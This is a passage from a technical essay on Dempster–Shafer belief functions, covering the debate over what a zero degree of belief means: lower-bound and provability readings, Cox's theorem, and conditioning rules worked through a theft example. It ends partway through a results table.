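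Levi's main example is a criminal case from Shafer's book. A close friend of the defendant swears that the defendant was with him at the time of the crime. By itself, this alibi would support innocence to degree 0.1. Strong circumstantial evidence would by itself support guilt to degree 0.9. If the two are independent, there are four combinations:

| | Circumstantial evidence sound (0.9) | Circumstantial evidence unsound (0.1) |
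|---|---|---|
| Alibi sound (0.1) | 0.09: contradiction | 0.01: innocent |
| Alibi unsound (0.9) | 0.81: guilty | 0.09: no conclusion |

The two pieces of evidence cannot both be sound, so Dempster's rule discards that combination and divides the probabilities of the other three by their total, 0.91. The belief in innocence is 0.01/0.91 = 1/91, the belief in guilt is 0.81/0.91 = 81/91, and the remaining 9/91 is uncommitted. The alibi has raised the belief in innocence from 0 to about 0.01 and lowered the belief in guilt from 0.9 to about 0.89. On Levi's reading, a weak alibi has led a juror who believed in the defendant's guilt to believe in his innocence as well.

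Shafer calls this kind of conflict "dissonance". In his book he says that it should make people re-examine their evidence and assumptions, but that expecting them always to remove it is unrealistic. Levi replies that everyone accepts that one part of the evidence can point to guilt and another to innocence, but that this does not mean the evidence as a whole supports both. That conclusion depends on Shafer's rule for combining evidence, so Levi thinks that appealing to dissonance to justify the rule begs the question.

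The best reply to the first part of the objection is that a degree of support is not a full belief. Smets describes a degree of belief as the strength of an opinion, while Shafer treats it as the result of comparing evidence with a scale. A belief of 1/91 in innocence means that the evidence supports innocence as strongly as a coded message would if it had one chance in 91 of meaning "innocent". A person can think that a message might mean either of two things without accepting both. None of the three remaining combinations in the table proves both guilt and innocence.

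One can still define full belief within the theory as a degree of belief of 1. Since Bel(A) and Bel(not A) never add up to more than 1, nobody can fully believe both a claim and its negation. If A and B both have belief 1, every focal set lies inside both A and B, so "A and B" also has belief 1. Full beliefs therefore meet both of Shackle's requirements. The juror fully believes neither verdict. Shafer later recalled being surprised that Levi had accused him of distorting Shackle's ideas.

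The second part of the objection is harder to answer. The table shows how the whole body of evidence can support both verdicts, but only to someone who already accepts the comparison with random codes. Shafer says he can give only "internal" explanations for the theory's structure, and that only a preponderance of worked examples could show it to be better than a rival. Abandoning Dempster's rule would not satisfy Levi, however, because the door log in the theft is a single piece of evidence that by itself supports both "Ann" and "Bob or Cal".

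Levi prefers to keep Shackle's requirements and to derive degrees of belief from hypothesis-acceptance rules that vary with how cautious the inquirer is. He sees these degrees as complementing probabilities and as able to measure the weight of the evidence. But Shackle's requirements would change the meaning of zero. If the juror has any positive belief in guilt, the juror's belief in innocence must be zero, even though the friend's testimony supports innocence.

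## Two other readings: the lowest compatible probability and the chance of a proof

On Shafer's view, a belief of zero describes the evidence and implies nothing about how probable the proposition is. Two other readings keep all the formulas but tie belief more closely to probability. On the first, the belief in a proposition is the lowest probability the proposition could have. On the second, it is the probability that the evidence proves the proposition.

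### The lowest compatible probability

A probability function P is compatible with a belief function if P(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every proposition A. It then respects the plausibilities too, because P(A) = 1 − P(not A) ≤ 1 − Bel(not A) = Pl(A). Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, state a theorem that was already known to Dempster. On a finite frame it says that, for every A,

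Bel(A) = the minimum of P(A), and Pl(A) = the maximum of P(A), where P runs over the compatible probabilities.

To see why, suppose the whole mass of each focal set goes to one of its answers. This gives a compatible probability whichever answers are chosen, because the mass of a focal set inside A always goes to an answer in A. P(A) is smallest when the mass goes to an answer outside A whenever the focal set has one. Only the focal sets that lie entirely inside A then contribute, and their total mass is Bel(A). P(A) is largest when the mass goes to answers inside A wherever possible, and it then equals Pl(A).

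In the theft, the 0.3 on {Ann} has to go to Ann. The 0.5 on {Bob, Cal} and the 0.2 on {Ann, Bob, Cal} can both go to Cal, or both to Bob:

| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared masses go to Cal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared masses go to Bob | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows are compatible with the evidence, and so are mixtures of them, which give Bob every probability in between. Bob's belief of zero therefore means that zero is one of the probabilities the evidence allows for him, whereas Dan's plausibility of zero means that zero is the only probability it allows for Dan.

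This reading also explains why two unsupported propositions can have a supported union. Bob has probability zero in the first row and Cal has probability zero in the second, but no compatible probability function gives zero to both, because "Bob or Cal" must have a probability of at least 0.5.

Not every set of probabilities has a belief function as its lower bound. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Judea Pearl (1990) considers three mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen, when all we know is that none has a probability above 1/2. The lowest possible probability is 0 for each event and 1/2 for each pair. A belief function with these values would need a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 3/2, but masses must sum to 1. Even when the lower bounds do form a belief function, it can lose information about how the probabilities are related. In an example from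 Fagin and Halpern, the probabilities of a and b are known to be equal and to lie between 1/4 and 1/2. The belief function preserves the two ranges but loses the equality.

Fagin and Halpern also describe a process for which the lower-bound reading is correct. Someone picks one of several non-overlapping groups with known chances, then picks a member of that group by an unknown method. Suppose a firm draws one of two departments for an audit, with chances of 0.3 and 0.7, and the head of the chosen department decides whom to audit. If each department has at least two employees, the belief that any given employee will be audited is zero, because the head may have decided never to choose that person. Each employee has an actual probability of being audited, and the belief is the best lower bound on it.

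### The chance of a proof

Pearl prefers to think of belief as a "probability of provability". In this reading, there is a list of logical theories, each with its own axioms and its own probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The belief in A is the total probability of the theories from which A follows.

In the theft example, each theory consists of the alibis and one of the three code tables. No theory proves that Bob is guilty, so the belief in his guilt is zero. Only the first theory, in which the code is Ann's, proves that he is innocent. The plausibility of his guilt, 0.7, is the chance that the evidence does not prove his innocence.

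Enrique Ruspini worked out a similar idea in the 1980s, in *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning*. In Ruspini's model, belief is the probability of *knowing* that a proposition is true. Nobody can know something false, so the probability of knowing A cannot exceed the probability that A is true. Belief is therefore both a probability of proof and a lower bound on the probability of truth. Ruspini showed that no tighter bounds are possible for a given state of knowledge.

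Pearl doubts that the chance of a proof is usually what people want to know. An engineer diagnosing a circuit asks how probable it is that a component is faulty, not how probable it is that nothing else could explain the symptoms. Replacing parts based only on the second probability could be a bad policy. Provability matters in some questions. The manager of a construction project might ask how likely shortages are to force a design change, as opposed to how likely someone is to choose one. A belief of zero would then mean that no combination of shortages makes the change unavoidable, although the builders might still make it for convenience.

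### Two notions with one formula

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, argue that a belief function can represent either a generalised probability or evidence. In a generalised probability, some events have known probabilities and others have only bounds, as in the audit. Evidence changes a person's probability function into a different one. A generalised probability can sensibly be updated on new information, which Fagin and Halpern do by conditioning every compatible probability separately. Combining two belief functions by Dempster's rule makes sense only if they represent evidence. Halpern and Fagin trace many of the problems that critics had found in the theory to confusing these two interpretations.

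This confusion leads to errors when evidence is combined. Suppose two independent witnesses, each with a reliability of 0.6, report the same event. Dempster's rule gives the event a belief of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Now suppose two sources each tell us that the event's probability is at least 0.6. Together, they still tell us only that it is at least 0.6. Each source alone produces the same belief function as a witness, with 0.6 for the event and zero for its negation, but it would be wrong to combine the two by Dempster's rule and get 0.84. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) explains that both statements are about one underlying probability function, so they are not the distinct pieces of evidence that the rule requires.

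The opposite mistake is to treat evidence as a bound. Betty's report that a tree fell on Shafer's car gives a belief of 0.9 that it fell and zero that it did not. Someone who took these numbers as bounds would conclude that the probability of no fallen tree is at most 0.1. But suppose that trees fall on parked cars like Shafer's on one day in 1,000, and that this frequency counts as a second, independent body of evidence. Before rescaling, Dempster's rule gives

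fell: 0.001 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.001

did not fall: 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999.

The rule discards the remaining mass, which belongs to the contradictory combination of a reliable Betty and no fallen tree. After rescaling, the probability that no tree fell is about 0.99. This is consistent with the earlier zero if the zero describes Betty's testimony alone, since her testimony gave no support to "did not fall". The plausibility of 0.1, however, would mislead anyone who took it as an upper limit on the probability given all the evidence.

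Smets similarly blames much of the confusion in the literature on the single name "Dempster–Shafer theory", since he counts at least five models that use belief functions. He thinks the models differ mainly in how beliefs change, so comparing them at a single moment hides the disagreement. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) rejects criticisms of Dempster conditioning that rest on the lower-bound reading, because the rule has no justification under that reading.

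A third option is to keep a probabilistic reading and change the rule. Kłopotek (2005), in *Transferrable Plausibility Model*, interprets plausibility as the maximum probability of a proposition given the evidence, assuming that all answers were equally probable beforehand, and replaces Dempster's rule with one designed to preserve that meaning. In one example, with the answers red, blue and green, combining the same two bodies of evidence gives green a belief of 0.125 under Dempster's rule and zero under the new rule, which leaves some mass on "blue or green" undivided.

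### Shafer's reply to Pearl, Ruspini and Smets

Shafer answered several of these proposals in 1992. He had introduced the name "belief function" to stop people from interpreting the numbers as bounds on probabilities, and he was disappointed that the debate was still going on. He accepted the theorem about compatible probabilities but objected that these probabilities have no meaning in most applications.

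Betty's 0.9 comes from witnesses who spoke about other things, and her words connect it to the tree on this occasion only. Shafer calls this connection "transitory", as opposed to a "permanent" one that holds every time the random process is repeated. The probabilities that the theorem assigns to "the tree fell" are not frequencies of anything Shafer has experienced. To get a frequency, he would have to imagine many such witnesses giving the same report and count how often it was true, which goes beyond the evidence he has. He also rejects treating the probabilities as possible degrees of belief among which he is undecided, because he sees no reason why degrees of belief should be additive without a link to frequencies. He therefore calls the set of compatible probabilities "a purely mathematical construct, with no conceptual significance".

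Shafer has a related worry that Pearl's phrase about provability makes a temporary connection sound permanent. If Betty is reliable, her statement proves that the tree fell, and she is reliable with probability 0.9. But Shafer does not expect that listening to such witnesses throughout his life will prove, 90% of the time, that a tree has fallen on his car. He also rejects Pearl's demand for the probability that a proposition is true given the evidence, because belief functions are meant for cases where there is no good basis for such a probability.

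Ruspini's model requires a joint probability distribution over Betty's reliability, her testimony and the state of the car. Ruspini and his colleagues John Lowrance and Thomas Strat motivated it with the example of a statistician who records how often the evidence proved something but not how often that thing was true. Shafer asks why any statistician would do that. He also objects that nobody has evidence for the missing frequencies, so belief cannot be a lower bound on the probability of A: "There is no P(A)." He adds that once a model does contain a probability for a falling tree, one can hardly ignore it when judging whether Betty is reliable. The one-in-1,000 frequency above, for example, reduces the chance that she is reliable from 0.9 to less than 0.01.

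Smets, by contrast, had separated belief functions from probability entirely. Shafer agrees that the mathematics can stand alone, but he thinks people who want to use it need standard examples to measure their evidence against. Without them, it is unclear how a belief of 0.2 differs from a belief of 0.3. Zero is the exception, because one can recognise an absence of support without comparing it to an example.

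In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl agrees with Shafer that the set of compatible probabilities has no conceptual significance, but defends provability. He argues that the proof is always from Betty's actual testimony, and that we can work out its probability from her reliability without collecting more witnesses. He also finds the distinction between transitory and permanent connections new to the literature and hard to apply. Even Betty's case has a permanent part, because her being unreliable is compatible with a fallen tree whatever she says. Pearl asks Shafer for a precise test, which is fair, because Shafer relies on the distinction to decide when Dempster's rule applies. But Shafer's objection to the lower-bound reading does not depend on the distinction. It only requires asking what the supposed probability would be a probability of, a question that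 can be answered for the audit but perhaps not for Betty's report.

### One belief function from two stories

Shafer's own reading depends on his comparison of evidence with a randomly coded message. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, tests that comparison with two stories about a spy trying to find out whether an enemy will attack at dawn. The spy learns that the enemy will attack, learns that it won't, or can't tell. She reports in one of two codes, chosen at random with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the message that arrives is "BANANA".

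| | First code (1/3) | Second code (2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| First story | "cannot tell" | "no attack" |
| Second story | "no attack" or "cannot tell" | "no attack" |

In both stories, the second code lets the recipient conclude that there will be no attack, and the first code allows no conclusion. Both therefore lead to the same belief function, in which "no attack" has belief 2/3, and "attack" has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3.

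A Bayesian would distinguish the two stories. Suppose that before the message arrives, the odds are a to 1 that the spy learned there would be no attack rather than that she was unable to tell. In the first story, the message multiplies these odds by (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. In the second, a spy who had learned there would be no attack would have sent "BANANA" under either code, so the message multiplies the odds by 1/(1/3) = 3. If a is 1, the probability that she learned there would be no attack is 2/3 in the first story and 3/4 in the second. The two probabilities differ unless a is zero.

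The example also counts against reading the values as bounds. Suppose the spy usually fails, so that a is 1/10. In the first story, the odds that she could tell rise only to 1 to 5, so the probability that she could not is 5/6. If the enemy is likely to attack when she could not tell, an attack is probable, even though its plausibility is 1/3.

A defender of Shafer can reply, as with the door log, that nobody has evidence for a value of a. Laskey treats the choice between the two analyses as philosophical. Anyone who accepts equal beliefs in the two stories should accept Dempster's rule too, while anyone who thinks "no attack" deserves more belief in the second story disagrees with how Shafer assigns beliefs in his own examples. One could also object that each of Shafer's codes gives a message a single meaning, while the first code in the second story does not. Laskey answers that this does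 not affect whether the message bears on the attack only through the choice of code. Laskey's criticism is strong against the 2/3, since even without knowing a, the recipient can see that the second message fits "no attack" better. It leaves the zero unchanged, because no code in either story turns "BANANA" into "attack" and the message therefore gives an attack no specific support.

### Where the readings part over a zero

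On all these readings, a proposition with zero belief may be true. The readings also agree about a plausibility of zero, provided that the belief function covers all the evidence: every compatible probability is zero, every theory disproves the proposition, and all the evidence counts against it. They can differ on whether zero is the right belief to assign.

Pearl has an example in which they do. Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no clue, so he tosses a fair coin and guesses "ham" on heads and "turkey" on tails. Paul wins on heads only if the sandwich is ham, and on tails only if it is turkey, so neither result of the toss proves that he will win or that he will lose. On the provability reading, it is correct to give winning a belief of zero and a plausibility of 1.

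Paul's probability of winning is exactly 1/2 whatever Mary made, because the toss is independent of the sandwich. The lower-bound reading is therefore wrong here, since it would take this zero to mean that, for all Paul knows, his probability of winning could be zero. Zero is a lower bound on any probability, but the lowest value compatible with what Paul knows is 1/2.

No belief function over the four combinations of coin and sandwich can fix this while leaving Paul ignorant about the sandwich. If heads, tails, winning and losing each have belief 1/2, every focal set lies inside either heads or tails, and also inside either winning or losing. Heads and winning share only one combination, heads with ham, and each of the other three pairings also shares only one. Every focal set would therefore contain a single combination, and the belief function would be an ordinary probability function,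 in which the beliefs in ham and turkey must add up to 1.

Paul could use a smaller frame, with only the answers "win" and "lose", and put 0.5 on each because he knows the coin's chances. Winning would then have a belief of 0.5, but the frame would no longer include the sandwich. Anyone who finds a belief of zero in a larger model therefore has to check whether the model omits something known, such as the coin's independence, before treating zero as the lowest probability the proposition could have. Someone who only wants to know whether the evidence proves that Paul will win can accept the zero.

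## The case for a single number whose zero is impossibility

On every reading of belief functions so far, a proposition with zero belief may still be true. Many Bayesians object to this and want a single number on a scale from known falsehood to known truth, so that zero means impossibility. Their main argument is a theorem that the physicist R. T. Cox published in 1946 and that E. T. Jaynes later made the basis of his account of probability. Cox concluded that any system of plausible reasoning that agrees with logic and common sense must follow the rules of probability. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still cites the theorem as proof that probability is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths.

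Jaynes imagined a robot that reasons sensibly about true-or-false propositions. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) reports that he required the robot to represent its uncertainty by real numbers, agree with common sense, and be consistent. To be consistent, for example, the robot may not ignore anything it knows, and it must assign the same values whenever it has the same information.

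### Van Horn's five requirements

Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, states the assumptions in full. Write v(A | X) for the value of proposition A given a state of information X. X is consistent if it never treats both a proposition and its negation as known truths. The requirements are, in slightly simplified form:

1. v(A | X) is a single real number. No value exceeds a fixed number, "top", which is the value of a known truth.
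2. The values respect ordinary logic. Equivalent propositions have equal values, and tautologies have the value top. If X is consistent and v(not A | X) is below top, then adding A to X leaves it consistent.
3. There is a function S, which never increases, such that v(not A | X) = S(v(A | X)) for every A and every consistent X.
4. The scale has no gaps, and three propositions can take any combination of the permitted values, the second value being conditional on the first proposition and the third on the first two.
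5. v(A and B | X) depends only on v(B | X) and v(A | B, X), through a continuous function that increases with each of them, except at the bottom of the scale.

Van Horn proves that any system meeting these requirements is probability on a possibly different scale. One can convert its values into numbers p between 0 and 1 such that

p(A and B | X) = p(A | X) × p(B | A, X)

p(not A | X) = 1 − p(A | X),

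and p(A | X) = 0 exactly when X shows A to be false.

This meaning of zero needs only the first three requirements. Let "bottom" be S(top), the value of the negation of a known truth. No value can be lower, because v(A | X) = S(v(not A | X)), the value of "not A" is at most top, and S never increases. Now suppose that A has the value bottom. Negating a proposition twice returns the original, so applying S twice returns the original value, and

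v(not A | X) = S(bottom) = S(S(top)) = top.

"Not A" therefore has the value of a known truth, which makes A a known falsehood.

Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025), in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, are even stricter about zero. They treat "evidence" and "belief" as synonyms and require every possibility to have more evidence than an impossibility. They therefore object to giving probability zero to a single point in an infinite space. Instead, they give it an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than any positive real number.

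### Why belief has no negation function

Belief functions break the third requirement. In the theft example, Bob and Dan both have belief 0, but "not Bob" has belief 0.3 and "not Dan" has belief 1, so S(0) would have to equal both 0.3 and 1.

If a belief function gives a possible proposition belief 0, no function S can map the belief in each proposition to the belief in its negation. The contradiction ∅ always has belief 0 and its negation, the whole frame, always has belief 1, so S(0) would have to be 1. The negation of every proposition with belief 0 would then have belief 1, so every such proposition would be ruled out.

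A proposition's plausibility doesn't determine the plausibility of its negation either. "Ann or Bob" and "Ann, Bob or Cal" both have plausibility 1, but their negations have plausibilities of 0.7 and 0.

Belief and plausibility together determine both values for the negation, because the two functions are dual. Bob's pair (0, 0.7) becomes (0.3, 1), and Dan's pair (0, 0) becomes (1, 1). Belief functions are therefore consistent with the idea that a proposition and its negation are two sides of one question, if a "value" can be a pair. In a 1976 passage that Van Horn quotes, Shafer wrote that a full description of someone's beliefs about a proposition must include their degrees of belief in both the proposition and its negation. Van Horn agrees that the first and third requirements must be accepted or rejected together.

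Van Horn's consistency test, in the second requirement, also depends on the negation. If we apply it to belief, "not Bob" has a value of 0.3, which is below 1, so the investigators can consistently add "Bob did it" to what they know. The test doesn't establish this for Dan, because "not Dan" has belief 1. The condition Bel(not A) < 1 is equivalent to Pl(A) > 0, so Bob remains possible on this test even though "Bob did it" has belief 0. In a system with a negation function, the test could use the value of A instead, because A is above bottom exactly when "not A" is below top.

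### Evidence for a claim and against its negation

Smets rejected the third requirement in a mailing-list post, *About Cox approach* (1999), and complained that Jaynes had barely defended it. He imagined hearing an unseen man cough behind a door. Coughing is common in people without lung cancer and more common in people with it, so the cough slightly raises the belief that the man has the disease. Smets did not think the cough should lower the belief that the man does not have the disease.

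Van Horn (1999), in *Re: About Cox approach*, replied that this conflicts with deductive logic. Exactly one of the two propositions is true, so evidence for one must be evidence against the other. Laskey (1999), in another reply, disagreed, despite not being a proponent of belief functions, and gave an example in which the extra belief comes from the uncommitted part:

| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Uncommitted |
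|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cough | 0.000001 | 0.95 | 0.049999 |
| After the cough | 0.00001 | 0.95 | 0.04999 |

The cough lowers the plausibility of "no lung cancer" from 0.999999 to 0.99999, so it does count against the negation, as Van Horn demanded, but it leaves the belief in the negation unchanged. Laskey adds that deductive logic also has room for propositions that nobody has proved or disproved. Such a proposition and its negation both have belief 0. When someone proves the proposition, its belief rises to 1 and the belief in its negation stays at 0.

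This answers the charge of illogic but does not fully justify Smets's intuition about the cough. If the cough were independent evidence for lung cancer, combining it with the earlier beliefs by Dempster's rule would slightly lower the 0.95, just as the alibi in Levi's criminal case slightly lowered the belief in guilt. It would leave a belief of zero in the negation unchanged.

In a later message, Van Horn (1999) conceded that he and Smets were using "degree of belief" for two different concepts. He still held that, on a single scale, a proposition with the same value as a known falsehood is "by definition, known to be false". He also asked what problem with Bayesian methods would justify the complication of a second number.

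### Life near Sirius

In his 1976 book, Shafer answers that Bayesian methods cannot represent ignorance consistently. He asks whether there are living things in orbit around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about this could list two possibilities, life and no life, or three: life, planets without life, and no planets. Equal probabilities give life a probability of 1/2 on the first list and 1/3 on the second. The vacuous belief function gives life the same values on both lists, as it did when Denœux split a possibility in two.

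Van Horn replies, with an argument he tentatively attributes to Jaynes, that the two lists express different information. The longer list has no entry for life without planets, so anyone who uses it already knows that life requires planets. If the four combinations of life or no life, with or without planets, each have probability 1/4, the probability of life is 1/2. Learning that life requires planets rules out life without planets and leaves the other three combinations with probability 1/3 each. The probability of life falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because of new information, so there is no contradiction.

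The reply is less convincing when the longer list only describes the same possibilities in more detail. If the list counts planets up to a maximum of two, it has five combinations, which are no planets, one planet with or without life, and two planets with or without life. If these are equally probable, the probability of life is 2/5. With a maximum of eight planets, it is 8/17, or about 0.47. It is hard to see why counting the planets should make life more probable. A defender could call each maximum a further piece of information, but anyone who knows what planets are already knows that a star can have several.

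Fiorillo and colleagues accept that the numbers depend on which possibilities one treats as indivisible. When the only possibilities distinguished are A and "not A", Fiorillo and colleagues assign A a probability of 1/2, even if A is "the sun will rise tomorrow", and attribute any absurd result to the choice of possibilities. This keeps the mathematics consistent, but it makes the probability of life depend partly on vocabulary. Jaynes tried to derive probabilities that represent ignorance by considering changes to a problem that should not affect the answer. Van Horn admits that this method sometimes leaves several candidates and sometimes none, but takes the wide use of Bayesian methods in science as a sign that the difficulty is not serious in practice.

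A Bayesian can also abandon equal probabilities. As Fiorillo and colleagues point out, Cox's axioms determine how to calculate probabilities from other probabilities, but not where the first ones come from. Someone who gives life near Sirius a probability of 0.1 can keep that number on every list and divide the other 0.9 among the remaining entries. Shafer's example therefore refutes the rule of equal probabilities, but not the use of a single number. The Bayesian still has to choose a number without evidence, and cannot choose zero, because zero would mean knowing that there is no life near Sirius.

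### The 1986 critique

*A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, 1986) brought Cox's theorem into the debate over how artificial intelligence should handle uncertainty. It divided the theorem's assumptions into seven properties and checked rival methods against them. Belief functions lacked two of these properties. They don't represent each degree of belief by a single real number, and they have no function that determines the belief in a proposition's negation from the belief in the proposition. The paper traces both failures to a third property, "completeness", which requires that one can assign a degree of belief to any well-defined proposition.

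Their example comes from Shafer. Fred speaks truthfully 80% of the time and carelessly 20% of the time, and he says that the streets are slippery. As with Betty's report, the belief in what he says is 0.8 and the belief in its negation is 0. A Bayesian needs two more numbers: r, the probability before the report that the streets are slippery, and s, the probability that Fred is right when he speaks carelessly. Bayes' theorem then gives

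p(slippery | report) = (0.8r + 0.2rs) / (0.8r + 0.2rs + 0.2(1 − r)(1 − s)).

With r = 0.1 and s = 0.5, for example, the probability that the streets are slippery is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The probability that they are not slippery is also 0.5, although the corresponding belief is zero. This probability would be zero only if the last term in the denominator were zero. That requires r = 1 (the streets were certain to be slippery before Fred spoke) or s = 1 (Fred is always right even when he is careless), neither of which is needed for the belief to be zero.

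Horvitz and colleagues note that most decision analysts would insist on assessing r and s, because one can always ask what a person would believe if a decision depended on it. They classify belief functions as a "generalization" of probability because the theory weakens some of the properties. They found the original certainty factors of the medical program MYCIN self-contradictory, but their criticism of belief functions is that the theory lets people leave out judgements they could make. Whether that is a fault depends on whether anyone has a good basis for r and s.

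### Halpern's counterexample

Cox's theorem also has a gap. Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructed a measure on 12 points that satisfies the usual conditions on negation and conjunction but is not a rescaled probability. The 12 points form four groups of three, with weights of very different sizes. The value of an event, given some information, is normally its share of the weight that the information leaves possible. But when the information leaves all of the last group possible, a tiny amount δ moves from that group's first point to its second.

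Let F be the function that gives the value of "A and B" from the value of A given B and the value of B. Each group determines one value of F. In the first group, for example, the first point has 3/5 of the weight of the first two points, and those two have 5/11 of the total weight. The first point has 3/11 of the total weight, so F(3/5, 5/11) must be 3/11.

| Relative weights in the group | Resulting value of F |
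|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

Multiplication is associative, meaning that x × (y × z) = (x × y) × z, and a rescaled version of it would be too. But by the second and fourth rows,

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19,

while by the first and third,

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.

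F is therefore not associative, and no rescaling turns the measure into a probability. Cox's argument from the logic of "and" proves associativity only for numbers that occur together in a chain of nested events, and a finite domain has only finitely many such chains.

There are several ways to repair the theorem. The mathematician Jeff Paris assumed that the values in such chains come arbitrarily close to any three numbers between 0 and 1. This assumption requires infinitely many events and, as *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) notes, excludes a simple coin toss. Halpern shows in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999) that one can instead add imaginary coin tosses to the domain, or apply the same rules to a large family of finite domains. Van Horn's fourth requirement is broadly similar. He argues that even a few propositions can take a continuum of values, because the information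 about them can vary continuously. For example, the probability that an atom decays within an hour depends on its measured half-life.

Other authors repair the theorem without a continuum of values:

- Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, require that one can always split an event into new subcases using values that already occur elsewhere in the model. This is enough when there are finitely many values.
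- Terenin and Draper require the rules to remain consistent when one imagines repeating the same event, which makes the theorem apply to dice.
- Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, assign values to unknown numbers as well as propositions. Their rescaling axiom requires the value of ax + b to be a times the value of x, plus b.

Dupré and Tipler's axiom rules out Halpern's measure, but it also builds in the negation rule. If we represent A by a number that is 1 when A is true and 0 when it is false, then "not A" is 1 − A. Setting a = −1 and b = 1 in the axiom then makes the value of "not A" equal to 1 minus the value of A. A defender of belief functions would reject the axiom for the same reason they would reject Van Horn's third requirement.

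Halpern has since accepted a correction from Paul Snow, who pointed out that Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumes associativity for all numbers. Halpern thinks this makes the theorem less persuasive, since associativity and smoothness together already make F a disguised form of multiplication. He does not conclude that people should abandon probability, which has other justifications.

None of this supports belief functions. Halpern's measure follows the ordinary negation rule, S(x) = 1 − x, and gives every point positive weight. So even where the theorem fails, zero keeps its Bayesian meaning: an event has value zero only if the information excludes it.

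### What the theorem proves against belief functions

The theorem shows that belief cannot serve by itself as a scale from known falsehood to known truth. Anyone who wants such a scale, and accepts Van Horn's other requirements, must use probability or a rescaled version of it. The theorem assumes that one number is enough, so it does not show that belief functions are inconsistent. Van Horn acknowledges that he cannot make a compelling case for every requirement, and he considers the single-number requirement perhaps the most important point of disagreement. He also notes that Smets has a different set of requirements that leads to belief functions.

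Van Horn's remaining arguments for a single number are practical. A single number is simpler, and it lets people choose the action with the highest expected utility. It also makes any two propositions comparable, which a pair of numbers does not. In the theft, Ann has a higher belief than Bob but a lower plausibility. On a single scale, one suspect would have to rank above the other, or the two would have to tie. Shafer can reply that the door log gives no basis for either ranking or for a tie.

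Reaching Shafer's theory requires more than dropping the demand for comparability. Arnborg and Sjödin argue that if one keeps their other assumptions but lets some propositions be incomparable, the result is a set of probability functions, and they relate Dempster–Shafer theory to this approach. That would bring back the reading of belief as the lowest compatible probability, which Shafer rejects. To keep his own reading, he must reject the demand for additive degrees of belief as well as the demand for a single number.

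## Conditioning: three rules and what they do to an unsupported proposition

Suppose investigators learn that Cal was abroad on the night of the theft. Dan and Eve already have alibis, so the thief is Ann or Bob. In ordinary probability, the ratio formula would give the new probability that Bob is the thief. Belief functions have several replacements for that formula, and they give very different values for Bob.

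The three main rules differ in how they handle focal sets that lie partly inside and partly outside H, the proposition learned. Here H is {Ann, Bob}. The focal set {Ann} lies inside H, so its mass stays where it is. But {Bob, Cal} and {Ann, Bob, Cal} are each partly inside and partly outside, and their combined mass is 0.7. If no focal set is split this way, the three rules give the same result. For a probability function, whose focal sets contain only one answer each, they all reduce to the ordinary formula for conditional probability.

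### The formulas

Dempster conditioning moves the mass of each focal set to the part of it that lies inside H. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare this to pressing a cookie cutter in the shape of H onto every focal set. Sets that lie wholly outside H leave nothing in the cutter, so the rule discards their mass and divides the rest by its total, which is Pl(H). Hence

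Pl(A | H) = Pl(A ∩ H) / Pl(H), for Pl(H) > 0.

By duality, the belief is

Bel(A | H) = [Bel(A ∪ not H) − Bel(not H)] / [1 − Bel(not H)].

Geometric conditioning keeps only the focal sets that lie entirely inside H. It discards all the others, including those that straddle the boundary, and divides what is left by its total, Bel(H):

Bel(A | H) = Bel(A ∩ H) / Bel(H), for Bel(H) > 0.

The corresponding plausibility is 1 − Bel(H ∩ not A) / Bel(H). Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed this rule in 1977 as an alternative to Dempster's.

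The lower-bound rule of Fagin and Halpern conditions every compatible probability on H in the ordinary way and takes the lowest and highest results:

Bel(A | H) = Bel(A ∩ H) / [Bel(A ∩ H) + Pl(H ∩ not A)]

Pl(A | H) = Pl(A ∩ H) / [Pl(A ∩ H) + Bel(H ∩ not A)].

The first formula comes from writing P(A | H) as P(A ∩ H) divided by the sum P(A ∩ H) + P(H ∩ not A). This ratio is smallest when P(A ∩ H) is as low as possible and P(H ∩ not A) is as high as possible. One compatible probability achieves both. It assigns each focal set's mass to an answer in H ∩ not A if the set contains one, and otherwise to an answer outside H if the set contains one. Only focal sets wholly inside A ∩ H then contribute to P(A ∩ H), so its value is Bel(A ∩ H), while P(H ∩ not A) reaches Pl(H ∩ not A).

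Fagin and Halpern define the rule only for Bel(H) > 0, which ensures that every compatible probability function gives H a positive probability. They found the same formula in several earlier works that did not cite one another, including Dempster's 1967 paper, where it was "lost in a welter of notation".

### Clearing Cal

The table gives the results of applying each rule to the theft when the investigators learn that the thief is Ann or Bob.

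| | Belief in Ann | Plausibility of Ann | Belief in Bob | Plausibility of Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Cal is cleared | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Dempster conditioning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
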